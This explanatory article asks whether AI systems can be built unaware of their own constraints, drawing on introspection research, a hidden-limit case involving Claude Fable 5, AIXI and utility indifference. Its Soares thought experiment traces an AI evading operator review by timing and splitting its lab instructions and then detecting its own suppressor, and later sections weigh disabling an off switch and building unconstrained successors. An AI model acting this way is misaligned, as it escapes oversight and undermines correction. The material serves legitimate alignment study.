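# Can an AI Be Built Unable to Notice Its Own Constraints, and Would That Last as It Grows More Capable?

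## What it would mean for an AI not to notice a constraint

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) limit what their systems can do in many ways. They train a chatbot to refuse some requests, remove topics from the text it learns from, or change its internal computation while it runs. An *imposed constraint* is any such limit or alteration that changes what a system can do, think or say. Often the system can describe the constraint. For example, a chatbot that refuses to help with weapons will usually tell a user so. But developers could also try to build a system that does not register the constraint at all, a designed property called *built-in unawareness*. This section considers whether anyone can produce that property and whether it would last as the system grows more capable.

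A case from June 2026 comes close. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 with a hidden limit on help with building the most advanced language models. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that a user could ask for such help and get a deliberately weakened answer without knowing it. Anthropic expected the limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic. In Fable's original system card, the safety document published with the model, Anthropic listed its possible methods as "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning" (reprinted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, 2026). Researchers protested, and within two days Anthropic made the limit visible. In the revised system card, Anthropic describes using classifiers (programs that sort requests by topic) to detect such requests.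 The Claude apps then pass the request to a less powerful model and notify the user.

Anthropic hid the limit from users, and the original passage leaves open whether Fable could tell when the limit was active. Suppose it could not. A user asks for help with a training system, gets a weak answer, and asks whether Fable held anything back. Fable says it did not, and it has no information that contradicts this.

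A designer might want an AI not to notice a constraint because an AI that notices one can reason about getting around it. It can split a forbidden task into harmless-looking parts, or look for a tool that the constraint does not cover. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that many automated attacks query a model repeatedly and use each result to improve the next attempt. A visible refusal helps the attacker measure progress, and a slightly worse answer helps much less. Similarly, a system that saw no sign of its own constraint would have little to guide a search for ways around it. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata, 2026) adds that a model that recognises an alteration to itself could behave differently whenever the alteration is present, which would make its test results a poor guide to its behaviour at other times.

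An AI that cannot notice a limit also cannot report it. Users had no way to report requests that Fable's hidden limit caught by mistake, and an unaware model cannot warn them. Such a model will also take on work that it cannot do well. If someone asks why the work failed, it may give a false explanation, much like what psychologists call *confabulation*, in which a person sincerely gives a false explanation because of a gap in their self-knowledge.

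### The parts of a language model

A language model, the kind of AI behind Fable and other chatbots, predicts how a text continues. It splits the text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of *layers*. OLMo 3 32B, the open model in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* by Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), has 64 layers and vectors of 5,120 numbers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network then transforms each token's vector separately. Both steps add their results to the vector rather than overwriting it, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how neural networks work internally. Information that enters at an early layer can therefore stay in the vector for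 many layers, whether or not a later step uses it.

The numbers in these vectors are the model's *activations*, and they change with every input. The *weights*, which determine what each layer computes, stay the same while the model runs. Developers set the weights by training the model. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. *Fine-tuning* trains it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, for instance to turn a text predictor into a helpful assistant.

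Retraining all the weights of a large model is expensive, so developers often leave them unchanged and train an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights. A common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds the product of two thin grids of numbers to a large grid of weights. For a grid of 5,120 by 5,120 weights, an adapter of width 8 has about 82,000 numbers, or 0.3% of the 26 million in the original.

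A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to tell from a model's activations whether an input has some property. They train it on labeled activations from inputs with and without the property. For a vector of activations h, the probe computes ŷ = g(Wh + b), where W and b are learned in training and g turns the result into a prediction. If the probe does well on inputs outside its training set, the activations carry information about the property.

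*Steering* changes a model's activations while it runs. Researchers choose a vector v, often the average activations during one behaviour minus the average during another, and add it to the activations h: h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, advises against relying on the idea that v is the direction of a single concept, such as "weak answers", because a network may process an added vector in complicated ways. A vector that weakens answers may therefore have other effects too.

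Anthropic's possible methods for Fable would have put the constraint in different places. Prompt modification changes the input text, which the model processes like any other text and could in principle repeat. Steering changes the activations. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which includes LoRA, changes or adds a small number of weights. With steering or fine-tuning, the model has no added text to read. It would have to infer the change from the effects on its own computation, as Izawa and colleagues point out for alterations of this kind.

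### Trace, use and report

An AI can "notice" a constraint in three senses. It may contain a *trace*, which is information about the constraint, whether or not anything uses it. The trace may affect what the AI does. The AI may also give a *self-report*, which is a statement about its own states, limits or habits. The *readout* is the process that turns a trace into a self-report or a deliberate action.

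Rubin and colleagues designed an experiment that measures both trace and report. The model reads nine numbered sentences, such as "The dog barks loudly." The researchers add the same vector to the activations of every token in one sentence, without changing the words. The prompt then asks which sentence was altered, and the researchers take the digit the model scores highest as its answer. On the same trials, a probe uses the activations at the last token to pick one of the nine sentences. Guessing would be right one time in nine. If the probe is right and the model is wrong, the activations contain a trace that the model did not report.

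Effects on behaviour need more care, since a constraint changes behaviour by definition. A flat tyre changes how a car drives, and nobody would say that the car has noticed. What counts is a change that depends on information about the constraint, such as extra checking of answers or a switch to another tool. A probe cannot settle this, because activations can contain leftover information that no later step uses. Barez and colleagues describe a test called *amnesic probing*, in which researchers erase the trace and see what changes. They take the direction w that a probe has learned and subtract the part of the activations that lies along it:

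h′ = h − (h·w / w·w) w

If the behaviour changes, that is evidence that the model was using the information, although the erasure may also have damaged something else. If the behaviour stays the same, the model may still have been using the information, because it may also hold it in another form.

Five invented cases, each with a real limit in place, separate the three meanings:

| Case | Trace inside? | Trace affects other behaviour? | Self-report of the limit? |
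|---|---|---|---|
| A chess program runs on a computer that its owner switches off at midnight | No | No | No |
| Steering shifts a model's activations, and no later step uses the shift as a sign of steering | Yes | No | No |
| A model checks its work more often when it detects the limit, but denies having one | Yes | Yes | No |
| A model detects the limit, changes its plan and tells the user why | Yes | Yes | Yes |
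| A model answers "yes" whenever anyone asks whether it has a limit | No | No | Yes, by luck |

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, requires more than accuracy for a report to count as introspection, because a report can be right by luck. The report must causally depend on the internal state it describes, through a process inside the model rather than through text the model has already written. The model must also have registered the fact about itself before or during the report, so that the fact does not first appear in the model's words. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) similarly requires a report to depend on internal states beyond what the input provides. The report must also come from a representation of the model's other representations, such as a representation that something has manipulated them.

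These standards are too strict in one respect for a designer of built-in unawareness. A model that infers from its own poor answers that something is limiting it has not introspected by Lindsey's definition, but the design has still failed. Izawa and colleagues therefore examine both detection from activations alone and detection aided by the model's own text. The absence of a report is also not conclusive. Lindsey allows that a model might recognise its own state without ever putting it into words, and only tools that examine the activations could then detect that recognition.

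### Four ways to produce unawareness

The simplest way to keep an AI from noticing a constraint is to leave out the information that would reveal it. Developers can decline to tell a system about a limit, make a test look like ordinary use, or filter the pretraining text so that a subject never comes up. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a research digest, mentions filtering out whole documents or single tokens. If the omission is complete, there is no trace to find. But developers can only omit what they think of, and a capable system may infer a missing fact from related ones. Omission also doesn't remove the marks that altered weights may leave in the activations.

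Developers can instead leave the trace in place and keep the model from reading it. Izawa and colleagues make this distinction for compressed models, whose developers store each weight with fewer bits to save memory. Compression may leave a "fingerprint" inside a model, but the model may be unable to read it because training never rewarded that ability. Or the model may be able to read it but have been trained to deny the result. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) likewise distinguishes processing information about an internal state from regulating whether that information reaches the report. A user hears the same "no" whether the model lacks the ability or has learned to deny the result. The learned denial is probably less durable, because a model can unlearn it without having to acquire a new ability.

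Suppression acts earlier, on the thought. Developers might train an AI to avoid certain thoughts, or have a monitor check the activations and erase a forbidden idea as it forms, perhaps with the same subtraction that amnesic probing uses. The monitor has to detect the idea to erase it, so at least the monitor must contain information about what is forbidden. Whether the system contains a trace then depends on whether the monitor counts as part of the system.

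Developers can also build an agent whose model of the world cannot represent the fact. The chess program in the table considers only positions and legal moves, and the power switch is neither. A faster computer lets it examine more positions, but none of them contains a switch. Developers therefore have nothing to filter or suppress. This approach only suits narrow agents, because an assistant that is useful in the ordinary world needs a model of it that includes computers, owners and switches.

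### Two meanings of "hold"

Whether an AI stays unaware of a constraint can be a question about a design or about a single system. Suppose a steering vector weakens Fable's answers without Fable noticing, and Anthropic then trains a more capable successor and applies a new vector made by the same method. To find out whether the successor notices, researchers have to compare systems, either small models with large ones or one model at successive stages of pretraining, as Rubin and colleagues do with OLMo.

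The other question is whether the same system would notice the constraint if it had more time, more evidence or a reason to look. In a single exchange, Fable has one weak answer to go on. Over a month-long project, it could accumulate hundreds of failures on one subject and come across a news story about the limit. A user could also tell it. The model could infer the constraint from this evidence without any change to its weights. Stroke patients with *anosognosia*, who do not know that they are paralysed, are relevant here because doctors can show them the paralysed arm and follow them for months. They provide little evidence about more capable systems, since nobody can give the same patient a more powerful brain.

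A design might pass one of these tests and fail the other. A larger model could miss a limit in a short exchange, just as a smaller one did, and still work it out from a week of its own records. Short exchanges are also much easier to study. Rubin and colleagues score a single digit after one pass through the model, and in one of their tests Izawa and colleagues question the model with no earlier conversation. If a model fails to notice an alteration under those conditions, that is weak evidence about what it would conclude after a week of work.

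## A thought experiment: an AI trained not to think deceptive thoughts

The best-known argument against suppressing an AI's thoughts is a fictional story in *Deep Deceptiveness* (Soares, 2023). Nate Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. He was responding to researchers at large AI companies who had suggested to him that developers could simply train an AI not to be deceptive. The AI in his story has learned in training to shut down any thought leading towards deceiving people. It gets around this training, then discovers that some of its thoughts are being suppressed.

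Soares acknowledges two familiar problems with such training but sets them aside. Developers may lack the tools to recognise the early steps of deception inside an AI, and so can only penalise deceptive outputs. If they do have such tools and penalise whatever the tools flag, the AI may learn to deceive in ways the tools can't detect. For the thought experiment, Soares supposes that the training has worked and that the AI contains a *suppressor*, a learned mechanism that detects and stops deceptive thinking as it begins.

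### Delays at the laboratory

The AI's task is to design something like a bacterium with a diamond-like shell. It sends instructions for experiments to a biology laboratory, where human operators carry them out. The AI runs several lines of reasoning at once, which Soares calls threads. One thread drafts a batch of experiments, another adds more, and the list grows longer than any the AI has sent before.

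Before the list goes out, a thread checks the plan for flaws by simplifying it. Detailed orders for one soldier to attack a battalion might look reasonable page by page, but the flaw is obvious in a one-line summary. Here the simplified plan is to send a very long set of instructions. According to the AI's records, unusually long instructions have delayed the start of the laboratory's work, and the delays grow faster than the length of the instructions. Extrapolating from this, the AI estimates a more than 1% chance that this batch will lock up the laboratory for 200 years.

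The delays actually occur because the operators read long batches of instructions before running them, and often reject them. The AI has no memory of the rejected batches because its developers, following older research on making agents accept interruption, left them out of the data it learns from. It remembers only approved batches, each with an unexplained delay, and has no evidence that a rejection is harmless. Since the developers had trained it to be careful about large accidents, it treats the delays as a possible disaster.

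A person in this position would soon suspect that someone was reviewing the instructions, and might wonder how to avoid the review. The AI can't think this, because the suppressor treats any thought of operator review as a first step towards deception and blocks it. But the AI still reacts to obstacles and odd timing patterns, because developers can't easily train those reactions away, and it starts a thread to investigate.

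The thread makes some progress. Delays increase with a batch's length and novelty, and a long batch that resembles an earlier one causes much less delay. Delays also vary with the style of the operators' questions that day, so the operators may play a part in causing them. The obvious next thoughts are about review, but the suppressor deletes them and the thread stalls.

A *monitoring thread*, which repairs other threads when they fail, now takes over. At first the failure looks harmless, since a thread detected some interesting correlations and didn't follow them up. The monitoring thread schedules the follow-up, but that stalls too. It then tries a method that has worked on other problems. It translates the problem into a general format and looks for a solution there, much as a person might turn a question about sharing apples into long division.

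The format is a graph, a set of points joined by links, with a number on each link and a goal to reach. The AI has used such graphs for strategy games and for routing network traffic. In this one, some points stand for operators, and the numbers stand for how carefully each tends to check. Suppose, with invented figures, that the path for a long batch totals 9 through Monday's operator and 4 through Thursday's, and that sending a dozen short requests first lowers Thursday's total to 2. A search for the path with the lowest total picks Thursday's operator after those requests, for the same reason that it would avoid a slow cable when routing traffic.

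Soares's AI finds a plan of this kind, which is to wait for a particular weekday and send the long batch only after about a dozen much smaller requests. The plan evades careful review, and the suppressor doesn't react because it has never had to work on graphs. Extending the suppressor to graphs might also have damaged the AI's ability to play games or route traffic.

### How the AI finds the blocked thoughts

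So far the AI has got around a constraint without noticing that anything limits its thinking. Soares says he could have stopped there, but he continues to make a second point, which is directly about built-in unawareness.

The monitoring thread's solution is a graph, which is awkward to use in laboratory work, so the thread translates it back into ordinary terms. The translation should also show what went wrong in the original thread. If that thread had stalled because it lacked some fact, the missing fact should now turn up. But every step translates cleanly, and there is no gap in the AI's knowledge. This contradicts the monitoring thread's explanation of the stall, so the AI begins to examine its own reasoning. It then sees clearly that its thoughts fail to run normally on certain topics. The story ends with the AI starting more monitoring threads to fix the fault.

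The AI never observes the suppressor. It infers that something is wrong because it can solve a problem in one format but stalls on the same problem, with the same facts, in another. In this story, the trace is the pattern of stalls, and the readout is the routine the AI uses to repair any failure. Nobody designed that routine to look for constraints. A later review of *Deep Deceptiveness* makes the general point that a control system hidden from an agent can still appear to it as an error, which the agent then has a motive to correct.

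Soares doesn't discuss why the suppressor wouldn't delete the same thoughts again when the AI translates them back. Perhaps the monitoring thread only checks that each step has a counterpart, without carrying the thought through. Or perhaps the thoughts do vanish and the monitoring thread detects this, which would be even stronger evidence of interference. A suppressor that also erased every record of its deletions would be harder to catch, but it would have to interfere with the AI's repair routines as well as its thoughts about deception.

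### The argument without the laboratory

The story illustrates an argument with three premises and two conclusions:

1. Deceiving the operators would help the AI achieve its goals. This is a fact about the world, and it stays true whatever the AI's training prevents it from thinking.
2. Difficult work requires general methods, such as restarting stalled work or restating a problem in another form. Developers can't train these away without crippling the AI.
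3. The suppressor recognises deceptive thoughts only in the forms that came up in training.
4. Therefore, as the general methods improve, they will at some point reach the useful fact in a form that the suppressor doesn't recognise.
5. The AI can then compare the form that works with the form that stalls, and infer that something is blocking its thoughts.

The first premise is true of many goals, at least when human review slows the work down. The second is plausible, because an AI that couldn't restate a problem would be a poor engineer. The third is the least certain, because it is a prediction about how training generalises. A suppressor might draw on the same concepts as the rest of the AI and improve along with them.

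The AI's discovery depends on the third premise too. If the suppressor had covered graphs, the AI would have failed to solve the problem in every format, and it would have had much less reason to suspect a cause other than the problem's difficulty. A commenter on the post compared such barriers to odd facts about the world that make certain plans difficult, such as plans that require an enormous amount of computation. An AI will meet many problems like that for ordinary reasons.

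Soares supports the third premise by arguing that an AI gets better at restating problems gradually, over many tasks that have nothing to do with deception. By the time it first applies this general method to a deceptive plan, the method is fully developed, so the developers never see a weak early version of the behaviour to train against. If this is right, good behaviour in a less capable AI is poor evidence that a more capable one will behave well.

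Soares calls the story fanciful and unlikely, and expects the reasoning of real systems to be stranger and harder to read. He argues that this is no reason to dismiss it, because an AI's thoughts must have some organisation, and any set of mental tools flexible enough for the task will have some weakness of this sort, though probably a different one. That is a reasonable guess about flexible tools in general, but the story is not evidence for it, and nobody can check it against a system that doesn't exist.

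The story also assumes an easily detected suppressor, one that cuts thoughts off partway and leaves a stalled thread for the AI to find. Training might instead produce an AI in which those thoughts rarely begin. Another commenter suggested that a capable AI could learn not to think for long about situations in which deception would help it. Its reasoning would drift to another subject, and the monitoring thread would have nothing to repair. The AI might still infer the gap from its results, such as repeated failures on problems involving human supervisors, but it would need many such failures to notice what a single stalled thread would reveal.

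### A more ordinary way around

Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, another AI safety group, read a draft of the post. He asked why the nearest way around the suppressor would be a translation into a graph problem "instead of something far more mundane". Soares thought this was a good question and left it open.

The AI could also get around the constraint in a mundane way. It has learned that long batches cause delays, so it splits this one into short batches and sends them over several days. The operators approve each one without much scrutiny, and nobody reads the plan as a whole. Because this takes no thought about operators or review, the suppressor has nothing to delete, no thread stalls, and the AI learns nothing about itself. The constraint has failed just as badly as in Soares's version, but the AI is still unaware of it. An AI is more likely to discover a suppressor when the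 easy workarounds run out and it has to investigate why it is stuck.

Xu also thought that most people who want a non-deceptive AI would train it to report its internal workings faithfully, rather than merely penalise deception. Soares answered that this has a similar problem. An AI may understand its own workings but not care about reporting them to its developers, and shallow training in honest reporting may not keep up as the AI becomes more capable.

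### An AI that wants to keep its limit

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on the algorithms of the brain, replied that Soares's example was bound to fail. The AI applied its intelligence and planning to the laboratory task, which it wanted to complete, but not to being honest, because its honesty was only a reflex. Byrnes suggested that if the AI also had a strong desire to be honest, and endorsed that desire on reflection, it would look for subtle ways its own plans might amount to deception, be glad to catch them early, and check the translation into a graph as well.

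Byrnes sketched a way training might produce such a desire, using the example of a hot stove. Someone who burns a hand comes to dislike the thought of touching the stove. Wanting to touch the stove makes touching it more likely, so the person also comes to dislike the thought of wanting to. The result is a desire not to have a certain desire. Punishing an AI for deception could in principle work the same way.

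A commenter objected that touching a stove is a simple act, while deception takes many forms. To build a general desire out of scattered aversions, the AI would first have to work out what they had in common by noticing and investigating the blocks on its thinking, as it does in Soares's story. It might well conclude that they were obstacles to remove. The commenter also thought the AI's two aims were unevenly matched, because inventing a new kind of bacterium is a concrete goal, whereas avoiding deception rules out a huge and poorly defined category of behaviour, which is harder to specify with simple rewards.

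Byrnes saw no general reason for the laboratory task to win. Honesty gets in the way of the task, but the task also gets in the way of honesty, and an agent can care about both in a stable way. He gave the example of an agent that maximises

U = log A + log B

where A and B measure how much it gets of two things it wants. Suppose the agent has 10 hours, and each hour adds one unit to either A or B. An even split gives A × B = 5 × 5 = 25, while a split of 9 to 1 gives only 9. Because log A + log B = log(A × B), the even split is best. As either quantity approaches zero, U falls without limit, so the agent never abandons one goal for the other. It also has no reason to rewrite its own goals, since by its present standards that would make things worse.

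The formula proves that a stable balance is possible, but not that training would reach it, and Byrnes did not claim that it would. He pointed out that developers who punish deception also punish getting caught, and that an AI can't easily tell the two lessons apart. He also granted that punishment may be a poor way to create a desire that the AI endorses. If deception becomes unpleasant to think about, checking a plan for deception becomes unpleasant too, so the AI may avoid doing it.

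His reply matters here mainly because it no longer relies on keeping the AI unaware of its constraint. An AI that searches its plans for hidden deception has to know what deception is and that it is trying to avoid it. It can read about its own training without weakening the constraint, because it wants the constraint. If Byrnes is right, the constraint may last, but only in an AI that is fully aware of it.

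Another commenter proposed a broader suppressor, with much the same result. It would score whole plans rather than delete single thoughts, marking down deceptive plans and any plan to gain the benefits of deception without technically deceiving anyone. The commenter imagined a business run by people with strict moral rules. Someone proposes having a computer search for the most profitable series of steps and hiring contractors to carry them out. A colleague objects that this is just a way around the rules. An AI with a similar check built in could still find a workaround by accident, but it wouldn't search for one.

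To catch the graph plan, the wider suppressor would have to translate it back into ordinary terms and examine it from several angles. Other commenters raised two objections. One was that no fixed procedure could keep up with an AI that keeps inventing new ways to restate problems. The suppressor would have to use the AI's full intelligence, and getting an AI to commit so thoroughly to any goal is the problem researchers had hoped to avoid. The other was that a suppressor strict enough to stop all such searches would also block much of the AI's thinking about people, making it far less capable. The suppressor would also have to understand deception thoroughly, a difficulty Jean-Paul Sartre raised about the censor in Freud's theory of the mind. And the commenter who proposed the design describes the AI as "knowingly averse" to deception, so this design doesn't keep it unaware either.

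### Successors and later versions of the argument

In an extreme case that Soares describes in a footnote, the AI decides it isn't smart enough for the task and writes another AI to do it. It doesn't copy the suppressor into the new AI, and the new AI is deceptive. Leaving something out of a program is not itself deceptive, so the omission would not trigger a suppressor that learned to recognise thoughts about manipulating people. The first AI may not even know it has a suppressor. It could leave the mechanism out simply because it never thought of it, as a person writing down a recipe might leave out their habit of tasting the sauce.

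Unawareness makes this case worse because the AI can't deliberately build its limit into a successor, as it could if it knew about the limit and endorsed it. Its developers would therefore have to inspect everything it builds. Soares adds that building a whole new AI is one end of a range. At the other end, an AI combines pieces of its own reasoning into a routine that takes a forbidden shortcut, without ever thinking about the shortcut anywhere the suppressor operates.

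Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute where he works, returned to the subject in the online supplement to their 2025 book, on the website If Anyone Builds It. *Smart AIs Spot Lies and Opportunities* considers a false belief instead of a suppressed thought. Developers might get a chatbot to believe that the Earth is flat by training it only on text by people who think so. But there is also evidence of the Earth's shape in the way ships disappear over the horizon, the orbits of the planets and the lengths of shadows. Even someone whose brain could not form the conclusion might realise that the facts didn't add up and that "some strange force" was at work. If that person could build new minds, one of those minds could reach the conclusion freely. Soares and Yudkowsky accept that a far-future civilisation with a deep understanding of minds could make the false belief last, but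 not that anyone could do it with methods like today's.

The shape of the Earth is a favourable example for this argument because it affects so many things that an AI might observe. Other hidden facts affect very few. The hidden limit on Claude Fable 5 applied only to rare requests on one subject, so an AI could do much useful work without seeing any sign of it. The operators' review in Soares's story falls between the two. It showed up in the delays, which depended on novelty, and in the operators' questions, but only because the AI sent work to the same laboratory many times. The argument is therefore strongest for constraints that interfere with a system's main task over a long period.

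*Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024) proposes a related mechanism that doesn't need threads or a suppressor. It is based on *stepping back*, which means dropping an approach that no longer looks promising and returning to the larger goal to choose another. An AI would get stuck on long tasks if it never stepped back and would never finish them if it did so constantly, so the efficient rule is to step back exactly when doing so would change what it does next. An AI that learned this rule from laboratory work might apply it to everything, including the aim of following its operators' instructions, and might then drop that aim if its preferences were unstable. This supports Soares's second premise by explaining why long projects would train an AI to question why it is stuck.

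Humans are a partial counterexample. People often step back from small tasks, such as opening a stuck drawer, within seconds. Yet many spend years on a career or project that they would leave if they thought about it for an afternoon. If AI systems are similar, they could become very good at fixing stalled work and still rarely examine the limits on their own thinking.

Soares sees two ways to solve this problem and does not think either is impossible. One is to ensure that the AI never combines its thoughts in a way that reveals that deception would be useful. This comes closest to built-in unawareness, and he thinks it requires a far better understanding of an AI's mind than advocates of the approach expect. Developers would probably have to approve each subject the AI could think about. The AI would have to alert them whenever a new combination of ideas suddenly made success look more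 likely, and a large staff of experts in AI psychology would have to review each alert.

The other way out is to make the first premise false by building an AI whose goals deception would not serve. Such an AI could consider deceiving its operators as thoroughly as it liked and correctly decide against it. It would need no suppressor, so it would have no blocked thoughts to discover. Designs that make an agent indifferent to being switched off take a similar approach, changing the agent's incentives without restricting its thoughts.

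## Formal agent designs that leave the constraint out of the agent's reasoning

The AI in Soares's story had learned to avoid certain thoughts, but its training missed some of the forms those thoughts could take. Some theorists avoid this difficulty by defining an agent mathematically instead of training one. They specify every possibility the agent can consider and the rule by which it chooses, so they can prove what it is unable to represent. They can also distinguish an agent that doesn't know about a constraint from one that knows about it but has no reason to act on it, even though the two look alike from outside.

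### AIXI and the anvil

The best-known agent without a model of itself is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000 as an ideal of general intelligence. At each step AIXI sends an action to its environment and receives a *percept*, made up of an observation and a reward. Its hypotheses are computer programs that take in its actions and put out percepts. AIXI drops the programs that contradict its experience, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. The weight it gives to percepts e after actions a is roughly

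ξ(e | a) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over every program p that turns a into e

If a 10-bit program and a 13-bit program both fit AIXI's experience, the shorter one gets eight times the weight. No computer could run AIXI exactly, because that would require evaluating infinitely many programs.

In AIXI's formula, the actions come from outside the program. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is simulating him. Nothing that happens in the game can change how the player chooses. But a real machine running an approximation of AIXI would sit inside the world it was learning about, and an anvil could crush it. AIXI has no hypothesis in which an object in the world destroys whatever chooses its actions, so it might drop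 an anvil on its own computer to see what happened. This is called the *anvil problem*. AIXI also couldn't represent a constraint that engineers had placed on its processor or memory.

*The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) includes a dialogue in which an imaginary defender of AIXI suggests attaching a scanner that reports the state of every transistor in the machine. Bensinger replies that AIXI could learn to predict the scanner's output but could treat it only as more sensory input. AIXI would still assume that its next action would follow from its memories in the usual way, because this assumption is built into its formula.

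More computing power doesn't let the agent fully simulate itself. AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI, considers only programs up to l bits long that finish within t steps, but its own computation takes about t × 2^l steps. If l is 20, AIXItl runs about a million times longer than any program it considers. Raising l to 21 allows programs one bit longer but doubles AIXItl's running time, so a larger AIXItl is even further from containing a full simulation of itself. Size isn't the only problem. Bensinger argues that if two identical AIXI-type agents met, neither could apply what it learned about the other directly to itself. More data wouldn't fix this, because the mistake is in the hypotheses the agent starts with.

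AIXI can represent an ending in a limited sense. Wyeth and Hutter explain that its interaction with the environment may stop, so the probabilities of the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. If AIXI gives 0.6 to one percept and 0.3 to the only other, the missing 0.1 is the probability that nothing follows. Bensinger has two objections to treating this as an idea of death. First, a program with a special rule for stopping is longer than one that carries on, so an AIXI that has never seen its percepts stop will give stopping little weight. Second, a program that halts represents the end of everything, whereas the world goes on after an agent dies. The first objection is the weaker one, because a program can also stop producing percepts by getting stuck, which may take no special rule.

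### What the missing self-model costs

Programmers could try to keep AIXI safe through its reward signal, for instance by punishing it whenever it approached a cliff. Bensinger points out that AIXI would then learn what the programmers notice and punish, which may not include unfamiliar dangers. It might also learn that punishments come only when someone's hand is near the button that delivers them, and walk to the edge as soon as everyone has left. If it suspected there was a large reward at the bottom of the cliff, small punishments on the way would not deter it.

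The agent would also be bad at improving itself. It has no hypothesis in which a faster processor leads to better choices, so it would pursue only the upgrades its programmers rewarded. Bensinger expects that an AIXI that built other agents to work in the world would soon learn not to build them like itself, because agents without a self-model would keep breaking. If so, its line of successors would eventually lose this kind of unawareness. The argument is informal, but it is a reason to doubt that a highly capable AI would keep the defect.

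Defenders of AIXI often point out that people believed for centuries in a soul separate from the body and still mostly avoided falling anvils, but those people also felt pain. One commenter on Bensinger's post added that small children make this kind of mistake and survive because their parents watch them.

A more promising repair would let AIXI detect interference without changing its hypotheses. At each step, the agent recalculates what it would have chosen in the past and compares those choices with what it saw its body do. Suppose that whenever engineers run a current through one chip, the agent chooses "right" and sees its arm go left. The agent can learn which physical events cause the mismatch and infer that crushing the chip would make it permanent. It still can't represent that its choices come from the chip, but it avoids anvils much as an agent that knew this would.

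That would be a failure for a designer who wanted the agent to stay unaware. However, the repair only catches interference between a choice and the resulting movement. If a constraint changed the calculation of the choice itself in the same way every time, the recalculation would contain the same change and the agent would find no mismatch.

Other theorists want the agent's model of the world to include the agent itself. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes an agent that must use its senses to infer a universe that contains and computes it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the obstacles to designing such agents, adds that the agent's model of the world has to fit inside that world, and that the agent has to reason about itself as a physical system whose parts can change.

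Wyeth and Hutter test the most direct change to AIXI, which is to predict actions and percepts together as a single sequence. They prove that this version can fail to learn a very simple environment where each percept repeats the last action. The failure requires an adversary to choose a sequence of actions that no computer program could generate, and the agent might never produce such a sequence itself. If the agent rescales its probabilities so that they add up to 1, it does learn deterministic environments like this one.

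Wyeth and Hutter prefer *reflective AIXI*, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) constructed earlier. The agent and the programs it considers have access to the same *oracle*, an idealised device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. The agent is then no harder to compute than its own hypotheses, so it can appear among them. Reflective AIXI still assumes unlimited computing power, and Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear how it would treat its own improvement. But it shows that a general learner can lack AIXI's blind spot.

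### An agent that knows about its off switch

Some designs leave the agent fully informed but change its incentives. Stuart Armstrong, then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed *utility indifference* as a way to stop an agent from interfering with its off switch. He examined the idea with Soares, Benya Fallenstein and Yudkowsky in *Corrigibility* (2015), a paper on agents that let their developers correct them or shut them down.

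Let p be the probability that someone presses the switch. Let N be the agent's expected utility if nobody presses it, and S its expected utility if somebody does. All three may depend on what the agent does first. Ordinarily the expected utility of an action is

(1 − p)N + pS

When N is larger than S, the agent gains by making p smaller. The designers therefore pay the agent a compensation of N − S, in units of utility, whenever someone presses the switch. The expected utility becomes

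(1 − p)N + p(S + N − S) = N

The probability p has dropped out, so the agent gains nothing by changing it. Here is an invented example with a warehouse robot that gets no utility after shutdown:

| Action | p | N | S | Expected utility without compensation | With compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work as usual | 0.4 | 100 | 0 | 60 | 100 |
| Disable the switch, then work | 0 | 95 | 0 | 95 | 95 |
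| Work, but provoke the operator into pressing | 0.9 | 98 | 0 | 9.8 | 98 |

The robot gives up 5 units of work to disable the switch when there is no compensation, but works as usual when there is, since tampering then takes time and gains it nothing.

This robot knows, and can explain, that the switch exists, that there is a 40% chance of shutdown, and why it receives compensation. A more capable version might estimate p more accurately, but it would have no hidden fact to discover, and nothing it learned about the switch would give it a reason to tamper. The robot leaves the switch alone because it calculates that it would lose nothing by doing so, whereas AIXI fails to protect itself from an anvil because it can't represent the danger.

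An indifferent robot has no reason to keep its switch working. Suppose the wire to the switch frays, and mending it would take 1 unit of work. The robot compares 99 with 100 and leaves the wire unrepaired. If it builds a second robot, it will leave out the switch if that saves any effort. It also plans as if nobody will ever press the switch. It never puts its load down safely in case of a shutdown, because that would take a little work, even though it correctly puts the chance of a shutdown at 40%.

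The compensation can also give the robot a reason to want the switch pressed. Suppose a delivery is equally likely to go well, with a utility of 100, or badly, with a utility of 20. If the operator presses at random, N is the average, 60. If the robot can arrange for the operator to press exactly when a delivery goes badly, the switch stays unpressed only for good deliveries, and N rises to 100. The robot then receives 100 for bad deliveries too, through the compensation. Designers can remove this incentive by calculating N as if an outside force had kept the switch unpressed, so that the calculation doesn't treat an unpressed switch as evidence that the delivery went well. But this correction doesn't give the robot any reason to mend the wire.

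Greater capability therefore poses a different risk to this design than to Soares's suppressor. The robot won't find a hidden limit and fight it, but it has no incentive to preserve its switch. A more capable robot can rebuild its surroundings and itself in more ways, and any of those changes could disable the switch.

### Ignoring one's influence on others

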